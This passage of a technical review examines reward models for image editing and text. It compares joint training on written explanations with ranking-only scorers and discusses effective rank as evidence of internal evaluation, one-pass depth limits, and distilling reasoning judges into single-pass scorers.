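On the older backbone, the method leads EditReward by 4.5 points on EditReward-Bench. Yang and colleagues did not retrain EditReward, so some of that lead may come from other differences in training. The two lower rows, for ranking only and joint training, give a cleaner comparison because they share data, architecture and settings. The newer backbone did no better than the older one when trained on rankings alone, so a stronger backbone doesn't explain the gain.

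The researchers then used the reward models to train OmniGen2, an open image editor, with a version of GRPO for image generators. On GEdit-Bench, where a language model grades edits out of 10, OmniGen2 started at 6.42 and gained 0.82 with the ranking-only model and 1.00 with Joint Reward Modeling. Repeating the Joint Reward Modeling run with three random seeds gave an average gain of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so its advantage on this benchmark is modest. The advantage is clearer on ImgEdit-Bench, where OmniGen2 gained 0.23 with the ranking-only model and 0.50 with Joint Reward Modeling. A stronger editor, UniRef-Image-Edit, improved by only 0.12 on GEdit-Bench and 0.08 on ImgEdit-Bench.

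Luo and colleagues obtained a gain of 0.45 on GEdit-Bench with GPT-4.1 as the reward model, but in a separate experiment with a slightly different starting score. GPT-4.1 is also hard to compare with models trained on EditReward's data, which includes human grades for edits of GEdit-Bench instructions, because those models had seen examples of the tasks later used to evaluate the editor. The ranking-only model and the joint model both have this advantage, so comparing them is still fair.

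*SpatialReward* describes a judge that predicts which regions of the picture changed and writes out reasoning based on them. It raised OmniGen2's score on GEdit-Bench by 0.90, similar to the 1.00 gain from the scorer that writes nothing. The experiments differ, so the small gap doesn't show which method is better.

Skipping the analysis may save less time here than with text. In Luo and colleagues' training runs, the 7-billion-parameter EditScore handled 576 scoring requests per update, two for each of 288 edits, and generated four analyses per request. This took about 18 seconds on eight H100 processors, or about 20% of the update time, which is the most that a faster scorer could save. With a text policy, the judge's analysis can be as long as the response, so generating it is likely to take a larger share of the time.

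### What effective rank measures

Yang and colleagues looked for signs that the explanations had changed the backbone's internal state. They ran the same OmniGen2 edits through the ranking-only model and the joint model, collected the hidden states, and measured how many directions the states varied in.

The measure, effective rank, starts with a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors and gives each a strength. Dividing every strength by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

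effective rank = e^H, with H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If one direction has a 100% share, the effective rank is 1. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give only 1.4. The effective rank therefore counts directions but gives little weight to those with small shares.

The effective rank was 46.9 for the ranking-only model, 78.7 for the captioned model and 91.8 for the joint model. The captioned model's reported entropy H of 4.10 would give about 60 by this formula, not 78.7. The other two models' effective ranks match their reported entropies.

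Yang and colleagues read the increase in effective rank as a sign of richer evaluation in the backbone. The increase fits the idea that ranking alone lets the backbone discard details. But effective rank measures how widely the hidden states vary, not what they represent or whether the scalar head uses it, and even random vectors can have a very high effective rank. Training a language head to name objects, colours and positions would probably spread the states over more directions even if the score depended on none of them.

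The paper gives no effective rank for the model trained on shuffled explanations, which leaves three models in which rank and accuracy rise together. The missing figure would have been a useful test, because if shuffled explanations had also raised the effective rank while lowering accuracy, the measure would be a poor guide to judgement. To show that the model had worked out a relation internally, researchers would need to change only that relation, such as the lettering on the sign, and check whether the score changes as it should. Even that would show only that the model detected the change, which it could do without following anything like the steps of a written explanation.

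The language head provides some more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues had it describe the faults in low-graded edits, then asked the editor to correct them. The 91 edits that had scored below 3 out of 10 improved by 2.39 points on average. However, because the researchers had selected these edits for their low scores, a second attempt would probably have scored higher even without advice. The paper doesn't compare second attempts with and without advice. Even good advice wouldn't settle the question, because the language head, unlike the scalar head, can work out a fault while it writes.

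### What one pass can take over

The joint model still scores in a single pass, so it is still subject to the depth limit that Xu and Sato describe for transformers that generate no intermediate steps. Training on explanations can change what the layers compute but not the number of layers.

Training on written explanations also doesn't teach the model to work out everything in them in a single pass. During training, the model predicts each token of an explanation with the correct earlier tokens already in its input. If an explanation of menu A adds up the prices one at a time, the model predicts "63" right after "54 + 9 =", so it only has to learn to add 9 to 54. If the explanation instead begins with "This menu costs 63 dollars", the model must compute the whole total before writing anything, just as it must when it scores the menu with the scalar head.

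Explanations that open with their conclusion should therefore train a one-pass scorer more directly than explanations that build up to it. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but their format for instruction following begins with the positions of the edited regions, which the model has to find from the pictures without help from earlier text. This may be one reason the explanations work well.

This fits the results of Li, Liu and colleagues, who trained small transformers with intermediate labels. Without writing out any steps, the models learned to compute moderately long sums modulo 7, but not to combine successive rearrangements of five items. Written explanations could therefore plausibly teach a discriminative model to check a budget, a word limit or a required ingredient, but they shouldn't be expected to teach it to follow a thousand cup swaps.

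Image editing is a favourable case by this standard. A model can compare every region of the edited picture with the same region of the original in parallel, so the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the size of the picture. The good results on image editing are evidence that explanations help with checks for which a single pass is deep enough, but not evidence about problems that need many steps in sequence.

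### Learning from judges without copying their words

A reasoning judge can also teach a discriminative model through its verdicts alone. *Z-Reward* (2026) uses a reasoning model (the teacher) to estimate how likely each possible grade for a picture is, then trains a second model (the student) to give the same probabilities immediately, without reproducing the teacher's analysis. If the teacher gives a 3 a 10% chance, a 4 a 60% chance and a 5 a 30% chance, the student learns all three numbers. They carry more information than a single grade of 4 because they show the teacher's uncertainty and that it rated a 5 as more likely than a 3.

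Chen and colleagues used judgments of individual qualities to train VL-MDR, which scores answers about pictures in a single pass. Three large generative models labelled each training pair with the three most relevant of 21 qualities, such as object counting or numeric calculation, and compared the two answers on each. The researchers kept a pair only if all three models agreed with one another and with the original preference label, which left about 321,000 of 414,000 pairs.

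The finished scorer reads the question, selects three qualities, and combines the answer's scores on them:

reward = w₁ × σ(s₁) + w₂ × σ(s₂) + w₃ × σ(s₃)

The weights w add up to 1 and depend only on the question, while the scores s depend on both the question and the answer. For a picture of a priced menu, the model could give most of the weight to numeric calculation. This would make the total price matter to the reward, but the backbone would still have to compute it.

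On the reasoning questions of VL-RewardBench, VL-MDR was right 69.1% of the time. UnifiedReward-Think, a reasoning judge of the same size, scored 65.6%. Skywork-VL-Reward, an ordinary scalar model, scored 60.9%, even though its accuracy over the whole benchmark was almost the same as VL-MDR's. So a one-pass model can do better on reasoning questions than a small judge that writes out its reasoning. But the three models had different training data, and filtering out a fifth of the training pairs may have helped VL-MDR by removing wrong labels. Numeric calculation made up only 1.1% of VL-MDR's quality labels, so the result is weak evidence about arithmetic.

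For text, *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines a scalar head with reasoning that is still written out during scoring. One model writes a chain of thought about a set of responses. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first with a scalar head, reads the responses and the chain of thought and scores each response. The scalar head can then use sums that the first model has written down, and the method avoids the coarse grades of a generative judge. Scoring still takes as long as writing the analysis.

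These studies don't show how much accuracy on logic a text model would keep if it learned from written explanations and then scored answers without writing any. The *RRC* experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to testing this, but only its generative judge learned from the annotators' explanations. Training the discriminative model on them too, and removing its language head for scoring, would show how much of the judge's lead on RM-Bench and JudgeBench a model can keep when it scores in a single pass.
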